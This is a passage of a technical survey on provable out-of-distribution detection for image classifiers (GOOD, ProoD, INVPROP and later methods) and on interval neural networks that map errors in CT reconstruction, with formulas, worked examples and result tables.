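where $(\cdot)^+$ keeps the positive entries of a vector and $(\cdot)^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. As with zonotopes, bounding the difference directly is tighter than combining separate intervals for the two logits.

The confidence at any point is the largest of $1 / \sum_l e^{z_l - z_k}$ over the classes $k$. Each $z_l - z_k$ is at least $-u_{kl}$, which gives

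$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{Conf}(x') \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad u_{kk} = 0.$$

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the cube, the confidence is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-1}) = 0.23$. If the limit is 3, the confidence could reach 0.69.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class. For a network trained with GOOD, they proved that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could raise the confidence above 22.7%. A network trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on the original image, but an attack of the same size made it overconfident.

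### Training the bound down

Minimising this bound directly fails at the start of training, when the $u_{kl}$ are enormous. GOOD instead uses the largest difference, $U = \max_{k,l} u_{kl}$, in the loss

$$L_{\text{CUB}}(x; \varepsilon) = \log\left(\frac{U^2}{2} + 1\right).$$

The logarithm keeps this term from dominating the rest of the loss, since a value of $U = 1000$ contributes only 13.1. When $U$ is small, the term is close to $U^2/2$, so training still pushes the differences towards zero. The full objective is the classification loss on familiar images plus $L_{\text{CUB}}$ on OOD images, multiplied by a weight $\kappa$. Both $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ increase gradually because training with IBP bounds can otherwise become unstable.

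The OOD training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images that also belong to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but some of the remaining images still showed objects from CIFAR-10 classes. A network can't be confident about CIFAR-10 cats and also have provably low confidence around photographs of other cats. Forcing a low confidence bound on every OOD image therefore reduced confidence on in-distribution images too.

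The quantile variant avoids much of this conflict. In each training step, it applies the full bound only to the fraction $q$ of OOD images with the smallest $L_{\text{CUB}}(x; \varepsilon)$. For the others it uses $L_{\text{CUB}}(x; 0)$, which penalizes high confidence on the image itself but not around it. GOOD₈₀ has $q = 0.8$, so with 128 OOD images per step it applies the full bound to 102 and the weaker loss to 26. GOOD₁₀₀ applies the full bound to all of them.

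### Adversarial and guaranteed AUROC

To score these networks, researchers compare unaltered familiar images with OOD images that an attacker has altered. Let $h$ be the confidence, $x$ a familiar image and $z$ an OOD image. The worst-case AUROC is

$$P\left( h(x) > \max_{\|z' - z\| \le \varepsilon} h(z') \right),$$

where every OOD image gets the highest confidence reachable within its own cube. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for networks of useful size, so there are two approximations. The adversarial AUROC uses the highest confidence that an attack actually found. A better attack might find more, so this is an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC. The guaranteed AUROC uses the proven upper bound on confidence, which makes it a lower limit.

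Suppose four familiar images have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and an OOD image has a confidence of 0.30. The OOD image ranks below all four, so the ordinary AUROC is 1. If an attack raises its confidence to 0.50, it ranks below three, and the adversarial AUROC is 0.75. If the proven upper bound on its confidence is 0.70, it is guaranteed to rank below only two, and the guaranteed AUROC is 0.50. The worst-case AUROC therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.75.

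A guaranteed AUROC of zero can mean that the bound is useless. On SVHN, networks trained with ACET had adversarial AUROCs up to 0.998, but their guaranteed AUROC was zero on every OOD dataset.

### Where the guarantees are strong

The table shows how much GOOD's results depend on the dataset. Each pixel could change by up to 0.03 for SVHN, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Familiar data and method | OOD data | Ordinary AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
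|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ | Classrooms | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀ | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀ | Handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

On SVHN, the guaranteed AUROC ranged from 0.973 to 0.998 across four OOD datasets, none of which the network had seen in training. A plain network's adversarial AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 0.111.

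An AUROC this high also implies a minimum detection rate for a flag with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images. An altered OOD image that passes has higher confidence than the 5% of familiar images below the threshold, so at most 95% of familiar images can rank above it. If a share $s$ of the altered images still triggers the flag, the AUROC is at most $0.95 + 0.05s$. An AUROC of 0.973 therefore means that the flag would catch at least 46% of the altered images, whatever the attacker did within the limit, and an AUROC of 0.998 means that it would catch at least 96%.

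CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much harder to separate. With GOOD₈₀, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.423 and an attack lowered the AUROC to 0.482, so the worst case is worse than random guessing. GOOD₁₀₀ raised the guarantee to 0.542, but its AUROC on unaltered images fell to 0.700, compared with 0.843 for a plain network. An operator who doesn't expect attacks would be better off with the plain network.

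For handwritten letters, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.033, but the best attack only reduced it to 0.538, so the worst case could be anywhere between these two values. Some letters, such as i and l, look like digits even unaltered, and changes of 0.3 per pixel are large. Without an attack, the same network separated letters from digits well, with an average confidence of 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters. A plain network averaged 91.5% on letters.

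These guarantees reduce accuracy much less than proofs that familiar images keep their class. GOOD₈₀ classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as the plain network. Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train a network for stability on familiar images, and it reached 71.2%. The difference makes sense because GOOD only has to make the network's output flat around OOD images, where it has no classes to tell apart.

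### The flag is still confidence

When using a network trained with GOOD, the user still flags inputs whose ordinary softmax confidence falls below a threshold. This takes one run of the network per input and no bound computation. The proof covers only particular OOD images from the test. If the confidence bound around one of them is 0.227 and the threshold is 0.5, every altered version of it within the limit will be flagged. For a new OOD image, there is no such proof until someone computes its bound, and the only evidence is that the test images usually had low bounds.

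Computing the bound for each incoming input wouldn't solve the problem. If an attacker has already altered an OOD image, the user sees only the altered version, but the relevant cube is around the original. A high bound on confidence around the received image is also normal for familiar images, so it wouldn't show that the image is OOD.

The width of the bounds would be an even worse warning sign for these networks. GOOD trains all logits to stay almost equal throughout the cubes around OOD images, so the differences between logits have narrow ranges there. It doesn't require this around familiar images, so a rule that treated wide bounds as suspicious would probably flag familiar images more often than OOD ones.

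### A separate certified detector

GOOD applies IBP to the whole classifier, which restricts it to fairly shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, gave the proof to a second, smaller network instead. In their method, ProoD, this network estimates the probability $p(i \mid x)$ that an input is in-distribution, while an ordinary classifier estimates the class probabilities $p(y \mid x, i)$ on the assumption that it is. For $K$ classes, the combined prediction is

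$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, i)\,p(i \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(i \mid x)\bigr).$$

The second term spreads the remaining probability equally over the classes, since an unrelated input gives no reason to prefer any of them. The classifier's own probability can never exceed 1, so

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} p(y \mid x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} p(i \mid x') + \frac{1}{K}.$$

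With ten classes, if the in-distribution probability is at most 0.2 throughout the cube, the confidence is at most $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain. The proof requires a bound on only one output, whereas GOOD has to bound the differences between all pairs of logits.

Meinke and colleagues train the detector first. Its output $g$ determines the probability through $p(i \mid x) = 1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$. For familiar images $x_r$ and OOD images $z_s$, the loss is

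$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \log\bigl(1 + e^{-g(x_r)}\bigr) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} \log\bigl(1 + e^{\overline g(z_s)}\bigr),$$

where $\overline g(z_s)$ is the IBP upper bound on $g$ in the cube around $z_s$. The first term uses $g$ itself because the method doesn't try to protect familiar images from attack. They then fix the detector and train the classifier within the combined formula, using outlier exposure.

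Adding a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ before training the classifier raises the detector's estimated probability that any input is in-distribution. This improves performance on unaltered images but weakens the guarantee. The value used for CIFAR-10, $\Delta = 3$, multiplies the estimated odds of being in-distribution by about 20. An upper limit of 0.2 on the probability then becomes 0.83, and the upper bound on the classifier's confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

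ProoD also corrects the growth of confidence far from the data. Its detector has only negative weights in the last layer. Along almost any ray, the outputs of some neurons in the layer before it grow without limit, which drives $g$ towards minus infinity and the in-distribution probability towards zero. The confidence then approaches $1/K$ instead of 1. But the combined formula never changes which class has the highest probability, so the robustness radius is the same as for the classifier alone. A flag based on a small radius could therefore still miss these distant inputs, even though a flag based on low confidence would now catch them.

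In the results below, each pixel may change by up to 0.01. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of nine types of animals.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Ordinary AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 0.999 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
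| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

The classifier reached 94.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for ordinary training. A GOOD₈₀ network that Meinke and colleagues retrained on the same OOD images reached 87.39%. Adversarial and guaranteed AUROC never differ by more than 0.014, so the bounds are tight and a verifier that needs more compute would add little.

The guarantees are modest. The guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 on SVHN images is close to guessing, though much better than outlier exposure's AUROC of almost zero under attack. Most of the loss comes from the shift $\Delta$ and from combining the detector with the classifier. The detector alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.656 on these images, though only 0.726 without an attack.

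Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that neither ProoD nor any other method available at the time could give a useful bound on how many altered OOD images would pass at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. GOOD's high guaranteed AUROC does imply such a bound when SVHN is the familiar data, but their experiments did not include that case. ProoD also needs a suitable collection of OOD images for training, and an attacker can still cause false alarms by altering familiar images.

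### Working backwards from a confident answer

GOOD and ProoD give a guarantee for each OOD image chosen for testing. A more complete check would find every input that gets a confident answer and determine whether any lie far from the training data. The set of inputs that produce a given set of outputs is called a preimage. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) describes INVPROP, an algorithm that computes a region containing the whole preimage, so no input outside that region can produce those outputs.

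The enclosure is an intersection of half-spaces. For a direction $c$, the task is to find a number that $c \cdot x$ can't fall below for any $x$ in the preimage. Suppose the outputs of interest satisfy $Hf(x) + d \le 0$, and let $X$ be the set of all valid inputs. For any vector $\gamma$ without negative entries, every $x$ in the preimage satisfies

$$c \cdot x \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in X} \bigl[\, c \cdot x' + \gamma \cdot (Hf(x') + d) \,\bigr].$$

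This holds because the added term is zero or negative throughout the preimage. The right-hand side is an ordinary verification problem, so INVPROP can bound it using the same linear upper and lower bounds on ReLUs as CROWN, and adjust $\gamma$ to make the resulting bound as high as possible.

Because $X$ covers the whole input domain, the first bounds on the hidden neurons are so loose that they are nearly meaningless. INVPROP uses the condition on the outputs to tighten the bounds on every layer, and repeats this several times. On a control problem, the repetitions reduced the volume of the enclosure by four orders of magnitude.

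Kotha and colleagues tested the method on a small classifier with two inputs, two ordinary classes and a third output for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They used 40 half-spaces to enclose the region where one of the ordinary classes scored at least as high as the OOD output. They compared the method with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact but slow way to find each half-space. An area ratio of 1 would mean that the enclosure is the same size as the true region.

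| Method | Area ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MILP | 1.47 | 1,562 seconds |
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 seconds |
| INVPROP, input domain split in four | 1.14 | 12 seconds |

Even exact half-spaces gave an area 47% too large because the true region is not convex. INVPROP followed the region's shape more closely by splitting the domain into quadrants and enclosing each part separately, and it took less than a hundredth of the time.

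This approach addresses the problem of distant inputs most directly, since it covers the whole domain and needs no OOD test set, but it is also the furthest from practical use. The network had only about 400 neurons, and Kotha and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They also ran INVPROP on an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values, but there they aimed to prove properties close to given images. Of 116 difficult cases, α,β-CROWN solved 48 alone and 54 with INVPROP.

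Enclosing all the inputs that an image classifier labels confidently would be much harder. The method is expected to work best with boxes in high dimensions, which need two half-spaces per input value. But a box that contains all handwritten digits must let most of the central pixels range from black to white, so it would also contain countless images that are not digits. Splitting the domain could help in principle, but a useful enclosure would probably need an enormous number of pieces.

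### Larger changes and later methods

The main criticism of the certified detectors is that their guarantees cover only small changes. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that detectors should withstand changes of 8/255, or 0.031, per pixel, because images changed this much still look the same to people. The CIFAR-10 guarantees above cover 0.01, about a third of that. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that certified methods can't compete at 8/255 with networks trained directly against attacks.

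Their own method, ATD, trains a detector on attacked familiar images, attacked OOD images and artificial OOD features from a second network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.943 without an attack and 0.862 when they attacked the OOD images at 8/255. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 0.648 under the same attack. When they also attacked the familiar images, ATD reached 0.693 and all the earlier methods did worse than guessing.

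The criticism fits CIFAR-10 better than SVHN, where GOOD's near-perfect guarantees cover changes of 0.03, almost 8/255. ATD's figures are also only upper limits on its worst-case AUROC. When Meinke and colleagues attacked ATOM, an earlier method trained against attacks, its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.241 at only 0.01 per pixel, far below what its published results had suggested. ATD has held up better so far, with its AUROC falling by only 0.001 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. An operator has to choose between a high score that a future attack might reduce and a lower score that is guaranteed against any attack within the limit.

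Later certified methods change what the proof covers. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, bound the confidence of any classifier by averaging its predictions over many copies of the input with random noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged confidence $G$ satisfies

$$G(x + \delta) \le G(x) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

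With $\sigma = 0.25$, a change of Euclidean length 0.1 can raise the confidence by at most 0.32. This bound doesn't rely on IBP, which gives loose bounds on large networks, but it applies only to the averaged classifier. In practice the average is estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and requires many runs of the network.

The Euclidean limit is also hard to compare with the cubes in GOOD and ProoD. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.55. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula's limit on the rise in confidence would then be above 1, which guarantees nothing. To protect against such changes, Franco and colleagues still add a detector trained with IBP, as in ProoD.

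*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) proposes a test called SPADE, which measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the nearest training example. It flags the input if this distance is extreme relative to the training data. The test provably detects adversarial examples only if the attacker's change is large enough, whereas GOOD's guarantees hold only up to a maximum change.

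Some recent work offers no proof. ROSS, a method by Stoica and colleagues, combines the median OOD score over noisy copies of an image with the score's stability. It counts stability in an image's favor only if the median score already suggests that the image is familiar, so stable but unfamiliar images don't benefit. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an attack that made OOD images look familiar reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence to 0.038, while the best version of ROSS still reached 0.588. Those attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, so one aimed at ROSS itself might do more damage, as attacks aimed at Kalita and Singh's stability check did.

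A detector can also stay within its certified false-alarm limit while missing most OOD inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes WARDEN, a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives and has a proven limit on false alarms. In one test, an attacker moved the features of each OOD input part of the way towards the nearest familiar example. Moving them a quarter of the way reduced the share of OOD inputs detected from 61.5% to 21.6%, and moving them three quarters of the way reduced it to 0.4%. The certificate held throughout because it limits only false alarms, whose average rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%.

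## Interval weights as an error map for medical image reconstruction

A flag on a classifier is used to accept or reject a whole prediction, but a reconstructed medical image can be accurate almost everywhere and wrong in one small region. Computed tomography (CT) measures how much X-rays weaken as they cross the body from many angles, and software turns the measurements into an image. In limited-angle CT, some angles are missing, so the measurements don't determine certain edges. A neural network can fill in these edges from patterns in its training images, but its mistakes tend to blend in with the rest of the image.

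Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks*, proposed marking doubtful pixels by replacing each weight and bias in a trained reconstruction network with an interval that contains the original value. The input stays fixed, and the network returns a lower and an upper limit for every pixel as well as its usual prediction. The widths between these limits form a map of suspected errors, with wider intervals marking the more doubtful pixels. As *CreINNs* (2024) notes, research on interval networks has concentrated on regression, although interval weights can also be used in classifiers.

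### How interval weights produce a width

Let $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ be the lower and upper limits on the neurons in one layer, and suppose none of them is negative, as is the case after a ReLU. The limits for the next layer are

$$\overline h' = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\max(\overline W, 0)\,\overline h + \min(\overline W, 0)\,\underline h + \overline b\bigr),$$

$$\underline h' = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\max(\underline W, 0)\,\underline h + \min(\underline W, 0)\,\overline h + \underline b\bigr).$$

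For the upper limit, each positive weight multiplies the largest value its input can take, and each negative weight multiplies the smallest. The lower limit uses the reverse pairing. As with IBP, this takes about as much computation as running the original network twice.

Suppose two hidden neurons have the values 2 and 1, and the output adds them with weights 0.5 and −0.3. The prediction is 0.7. If the weights become the intervals $[0.4, 0.7]$ and $[-0.4, -0.2]$, the output ranges from $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ to $1.4 - 0.2 = 1.2$. The width of 0.8 is the width of each weight times the value it multiplies, or $0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1$. In general, when only the last layer has intervals and no activation follows it,

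$$u - l = \sum_j (\overline w_j - \underline w_j)\,h_j + (\overline b - \underline b),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the limits on the output. The width is large wherever neurons with wide weights are active. If the network tends to make errors where a certain neuron is active, training can widen that neuron's weight, and the neuron then works as an error detector.

*Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty* (Oala, Heiß and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, describes the limits as exact bounds on what the network could output if its weights moved within their intervals. This claim is too strong when several layers have intervals, because the limits are then too wide, for the same reason as IBP's. *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024) points out that this overestimation affects every layer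 from the second onwards. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, aims only for an over-approximation of the output set, and tightens it by bounding many overlapping parts of the network separately and intersecting the results.

Loose bounds do less harm here than in a proof of stability, because training adjusts the intervals until the output bounds fit known images. They can still disrupt training, since interval widths can grow exponentially from layer to layer in very deep networks. Oala and colleagues recommend using a small learning rate or limiting intervals to the last few layers. For CT, they used intervals in the last twelve layers.

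### Fitting the intervals to known errors

Nothing in the forward pass says how wide a weight should be, so the method needs images for which the truth is known. For inputs $x_i$ with true values $y_i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\max(y_i - u(x_i), 0)^2 + \max(l(x_i) - y_i, 0)^2 + \beta\,\bigl(u(x_i) - l(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

added up over all pixels. The first two terms are zero if the true value lies inside the interval, and otherwise equal the squared distance to the nearer limit. On their own they would make the intervals expand until they covered everything. The last term charges for width, and a larger $\beta$ gives narrower intervals that miss more of the true values. Oala and colleagues suggest a $\beta$ close to the network's mean absolute error.

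Once training has fixed the weight intervals, the map for a new scan depends only on the scan. The original prediction always lies between the output limits because every weight interval contains the original weight. If the true value also lies between these limits, the error can't exceed the width of the output interval, but otherwise it can exceed that width by any amount.

The limits also respond to noise unrelated to the network's weights. Oala and colleagues showed this on a synthetic task, sharpening blurred one-dimensional signals of 512 values each. When they added independent noise to both the inputs and the targets, the intervals widened as the noise grew. Monte Carlo dropout did not detect this noise, because a network that consistently predicts the average varies little between runs however noisy the targets are. An interval network can account for such noise by widening the interval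 for the bias in its last layer.

### The coverage guarantee

The loss also gives a guarantee on coverage, here meaning how often the interval contains the true value. Raising every upper limit by a tiny amount $\delta$ changes the expected loss per pixel by

$$\bigl(\beta - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\max(y - u(x), 0)]\bigr)\,\delta.$$

This change must be zero at an optimum, so the mean overshoot above the upper limit is exactly $\beta/2$, counting values within the limit as zero. By the same argument, the mean shortfall below the lower limit is also $\beta/2$.

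Markov's inequality turns these averages into probabilities. A quantity that is never negative and has mean $m$ can reach a level $c$ at most a share $m/c$ of the time. Therefore

$$P\bigl(y \ge u(x) + \lambda\beta\bigr) \le \frac{\beta/2}{\lambda\beta} = \frac{1}{2\lambda},$$

and likewise below. Intervals widened by $\lambda\beta$ on each side contain at least a share $1 - 1/\lambda$ of the true values. In the CT experiment $\beta$ was 0.0001, so widening each side by 0.001 would guarantee 90%.

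The coverage guarantee applies only to the widened interval. Suppose that, for a given input, a pixel's true value is 0 in 90% of cases and 1 in the other 10%, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The best limits are then 0.011 and 0.90, since $0.9 \times 0.011$ and $0.1 \times 0.1$ both equal $\beta/2$. This interval contains neither 0 nor 1, so its coverage is zero. Widening it by $2\beta$ makes it include 0 and raises coverage to 90%, above the guaranteed 50%.

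If no activation follows the last layer, training only has to settle the upper and lower ends of that layer's bias, not reach a perfect optimum, because shifting either end shifts all the corresponding limits by the same amount. But a convolutional network usually shares one output bias among all pixels. The average then runs over pixels as well as images, so easy pixels, such as the empty air around a patient, can offset poor coverage inside the body.

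A more serious gap is that the bound isn't proved for individual inputs. The main text of the 2020 paper states it for any given input, but the appendix proves it only on average over the training distribution, and the journal version states it that way too. If the widened intervals missed every true value on 1% of the scans and none on the rest, overall coverage would be 99%, but that 1% might be the scans that need a warning. The appendix does prove that at least a share $1 - 1/(\lambda\alpha)$ of inputs have coverage of $1 - \alpha$ or more, which is a weaker guarantee. For 90% coverage on 90% of inputs, $\lambda$ has to be 100, ten times the widening needed to guarantee 90% coverage on average, and there is still nothing to identify the other 10% of inputs.

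Nor does the theorem make the width informative, since intervals of the same width at every pixel could also satisfy both overshoot conditions.

Later methods drop the assumption about the optimum. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022) takes an interval for each pixel from any model, then scales the intervals on labelled data until they contain the required share of true values. *QUTCC* (2025) is also a conformal method, and its average intervals were the shortest among the conformal methods on every imaging task tested. Shorter intervals usually came from dropout, which took 28 to 47 times as long to run, or a deep ensemble, which took about ten times as long to train.

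### The CT experiment

Oala and colleagues tested their error map on 2,580 CT images from ten patients, each 512 by 512 pixels. They used 2,036 images from eight patients for training, 214 from another patient for validation and 330 from the last patient for testing. They simulated a scan with a 30-degree wedge of angles missing and computed a first image by filtered backprojection, a standard formula that needs no learning. A U-Net, a common type of convolutional network for images, then removed streaks and filled in missing edges. They trained the weight intervals for 15 passes through the data.

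The interval method was compared with two baselines, Monte Carlo dropout and ProbOut. Monte Carlo dropout ran the same U-Net 128 times per image and used the standard deviation of the results. ProbOut trains a network to output a mean and a variance for each pixel. This changes the reconstruction network, whereas the interval method leaves the original predictions unchanged.

The intervals contained 76% of the true pixel values, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between training runs, and 89% of the true values for the synthetic signals. Neither result is a test of the theorem, because both were measured without the extra widening. Coverage also doesn't measure how far the remaining values fell outside the intervals. If the overshoot conditions had held exactly for the test patient, those values would have missed the nearer limit by only 0.0004 on average. Anyone with labelled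 scans could check the conditions by measuring the mean overshoot.

An interval can also suggest the direction of an error. If the prediction lies near the lower limit, the true value may be more likely to lie above the prediction. Oala and colleagues measured how lopsided each interval was by dividing its larger part by its smaller, then checked how often the true value was on the larger side. For CT, it was there 57% of the time overall and up to 72% for the most lopsided intervals.

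No proof supports this use of the intervals. In the earlier example, the true value is 0 in 90% of cases, and a network trained to minimise squared error would predict 0.1. The interval extends 0.8 above that prediction and 0.09 below it, but the true value is below the prediction in those 90% of cases. A lopsided interval shows which side a large error could be on, but an error may be more likely on the other side. The CT results suggest that the longer side was usually the more likely one, but not reliably enough to correct a pixel.

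### Does the width follow the error?

The main test asked whether pixels with wide intervals had large errors. For each image, Oala and colleagues computed the correlation between width and absolute error, then divided it by the image's mean squared error (MSE). They call the result the performance-weighted correlation coefficient (PWCC):

$$\mathrm{PWCC} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}\bigl(|\hat y - y|,\; u - l\bigr)}{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y, y)}.$$

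They divide so that a poor reconstruction with high uncertainty everywhere doesn't earn a good score.

| Method | PWCC (spread between runs) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 2,211 (403) | 0.00074 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2,170 (513) | 0.00074 |
| ProbOut | 190 (28) | 0.0067 |

The interval network's lead over dropout is 41, about a tenth of the smaller of the two spreads, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is better. The 2020 paper reports these numbers for four training runs and the journal version reports them for three, but the conclusion is the same either way. The spreads reflect only the randomness of training. All 330 test images came from one patient, so the results can't show how much the ranking would vary between patients.

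ProbOut scored less than a tenth as much as the others, but its reconstructions had nine times the squared error. Because the PWCC divides the correlation by the squared error, two maps with the same correlation of 0.6 would score about 811 and 90 at these error levels. The division therefore accounts for a factor of about nine in a gap of 11.6. ProbOut's large reconstruction errors are a good reason to avoid it for this task, but the PWCC mixes them with the quality of its warnings.

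The weighting also means that the PWCC mainly measures how well the map works on images that the network already reconstructs well, although a warning matters most on the others. An image with a tenth of the error counts ten times as much. A correlation can't exceed 1, so an image with the average squared error of 0.00074 can score at most 1,351. The reported averages are far above that, so images with much smaller errors must dominate them. The plain correlation, reported next to the squared error, would have been easier to interpret.

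In the experiment, the interval map followed the errors about as well as dropout did, but needed two runs of the network instead of 128. In the example images, both methods highlighted a poorly reconstructed region and a false edge that the network had produced. The interval map also highlighted other places where brightness changed sharply.

*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, from January 2026, maps errors using quantile regression, which trains a network to predict limits that a chosen share of true values should fall below. On a healthy brain, its map showed high uncertainty in the noisy region at the back, where the errors were large, while a baseline built on the size of past residuals showed high uncertainty all around the brain. This comparison was visual, since the two methods' uncertainty values covered a similar range.

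### Attacks and unfamiliar shapes

A reconstruction network can also fail when someone tampers with its input or when the scan shows something absent from the training data. In *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) tested the same three methods on both kinds of failure. They used the CT task and a second task, removing random noise from ordinary greyscale photographs.

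For the first test, they searched for a small change to the input that would produce a visible fault in a random 50 by 50 pixel square. They then correlated the change in the uncertainty map with the change in the reconstruction. For the second test, they inserted the silhouette of a dove into each CT image and replaced the usual noise in one half of each photograph with isolated black and white pixels. They then correlated the change in the map with the altered region.

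| Method | Photographs, attack | Photographs, new noise | CT, attack | CT, dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ProbOut | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The interval network did best in three of the four tests. In the two tests with unfamiliar features, its advantage is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 0.04 for any method. In the CT attack, its lead over ProbOut is smaller than ProbOut's standard deviation of 0.12. The comparison with dropout is harder to judge because Macdonald and colleagues list 16 runs per CT image for dropout, while the journal version lists 128 and gives the same correlations.

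These results are better than those of the main CT test, but a hospital could not compute the scores, because each one compares the map for an altered image with the map for the same image before the alteration. In use, only the altered scan exists, and its map also contains the ordinary uncertainty about edges and noise. The journal version acknowledges this. The scores also ignore the sign of the change, so a decrease in uncertainty at the dove would score just as well as an increase.

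The dove test has another weakness as a test of error detection, because it counts a warning as correct wherever the input changed, even if the network reconstructed the dove correctly. That makes it closer to pixel-by-pixel OOD detection. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply in either test, since it holds only for inputs like the training data. The attacks targeted only the reconstruction. None of these tests examined an attacker who knew about the interval map and could also try to keep the widths small.

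### Interval methods on physical models

Each pixel in a medical image has only one true value, which doesn't show how wide its interval should be. Physical models allow a stricter check. If an engineer knows the range of a material property, a simulation can compute the range of the result, which can then be compared with the network's interval. Faza and colleagues ran this check on surrogate models, which are networks trained to imitate slow simulations. They compared interval weights with IBP, CROWN and an ordinary network with separate outputs for the lower and upper limits. They also trained versions of IBP and CROWN to match only the midpoint of each range.

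The tasks included a one-dimensional Poisson equation and fluid flow through a two-dimensional porous material. In the easier setting, the training data contained true input and output ranges. In the more realistic setting, the data contained only single values, so Faza and colleagues grouped similar inputs and used the smallest and largest outputs in each group to approximate the ranges.

The table gives the results with the most training data. The first number is the computed interval's average width relative to the true range, so 1 is ideal. The second is the share of the true range that the interval covered. These are variants of PINAW and PICP.

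| Method | 1D, true ranges | 1D, single values | 2D, true ranges | 2D, single values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 1.0, 89% | 0.6, 29% | 1.0, 80% | 1.4, 82% |
| IBP | 2.1, 69% | 0.6, 23% | 1.6, 93% | 1.5, 77% |
| CROWN | 1.1, 90% | 0.6, 25% | 1.5, 94% | 1.5, 85% |
| CROWN, midpoint | 2.2, 97% | 1.2, 86% | 1.8, 98% | 1.8, 93% |
| Interval weights | 1.0, 93% | 107, 86% | 1.1, 72% | 1.5, 37% |

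Interval weights gave the best result in the first column and the worst in the last. With single values in one dimension, some training runs failed altogether, and the intervals were on average more than a hundred times too wide, though a few extreme cases dominate that average. In two dimensions, the intervals were 1.5 times as wide as the true ranges but covered little more than a third of them, so they were mostly in the wrong place. Faza and colleagues attribute the erratic results to the overestimation in interval arithmetic, which also makes training harder.

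CROWN's intervals in the second column are too narrow even though it over-approximates, because they enclose only the surrogate's outputs, and this surrogate was trained on approximate ranges that were often wrong. The midpoint version, which was not trained to reproduce those ranges, covered far more.

The comparison doesn't test whether errors are larger where intervals are wider. Its interval networks also learned from ranges, while Oala and colleagues cautiously widened a network that was already trained. The failures may therefore not apply to CT. But they show that interval weights can work well on one task and badly on a similar one, so a hospital that wanted to use such a map on a new scanner would first have to compare it with known errors on that scanner.

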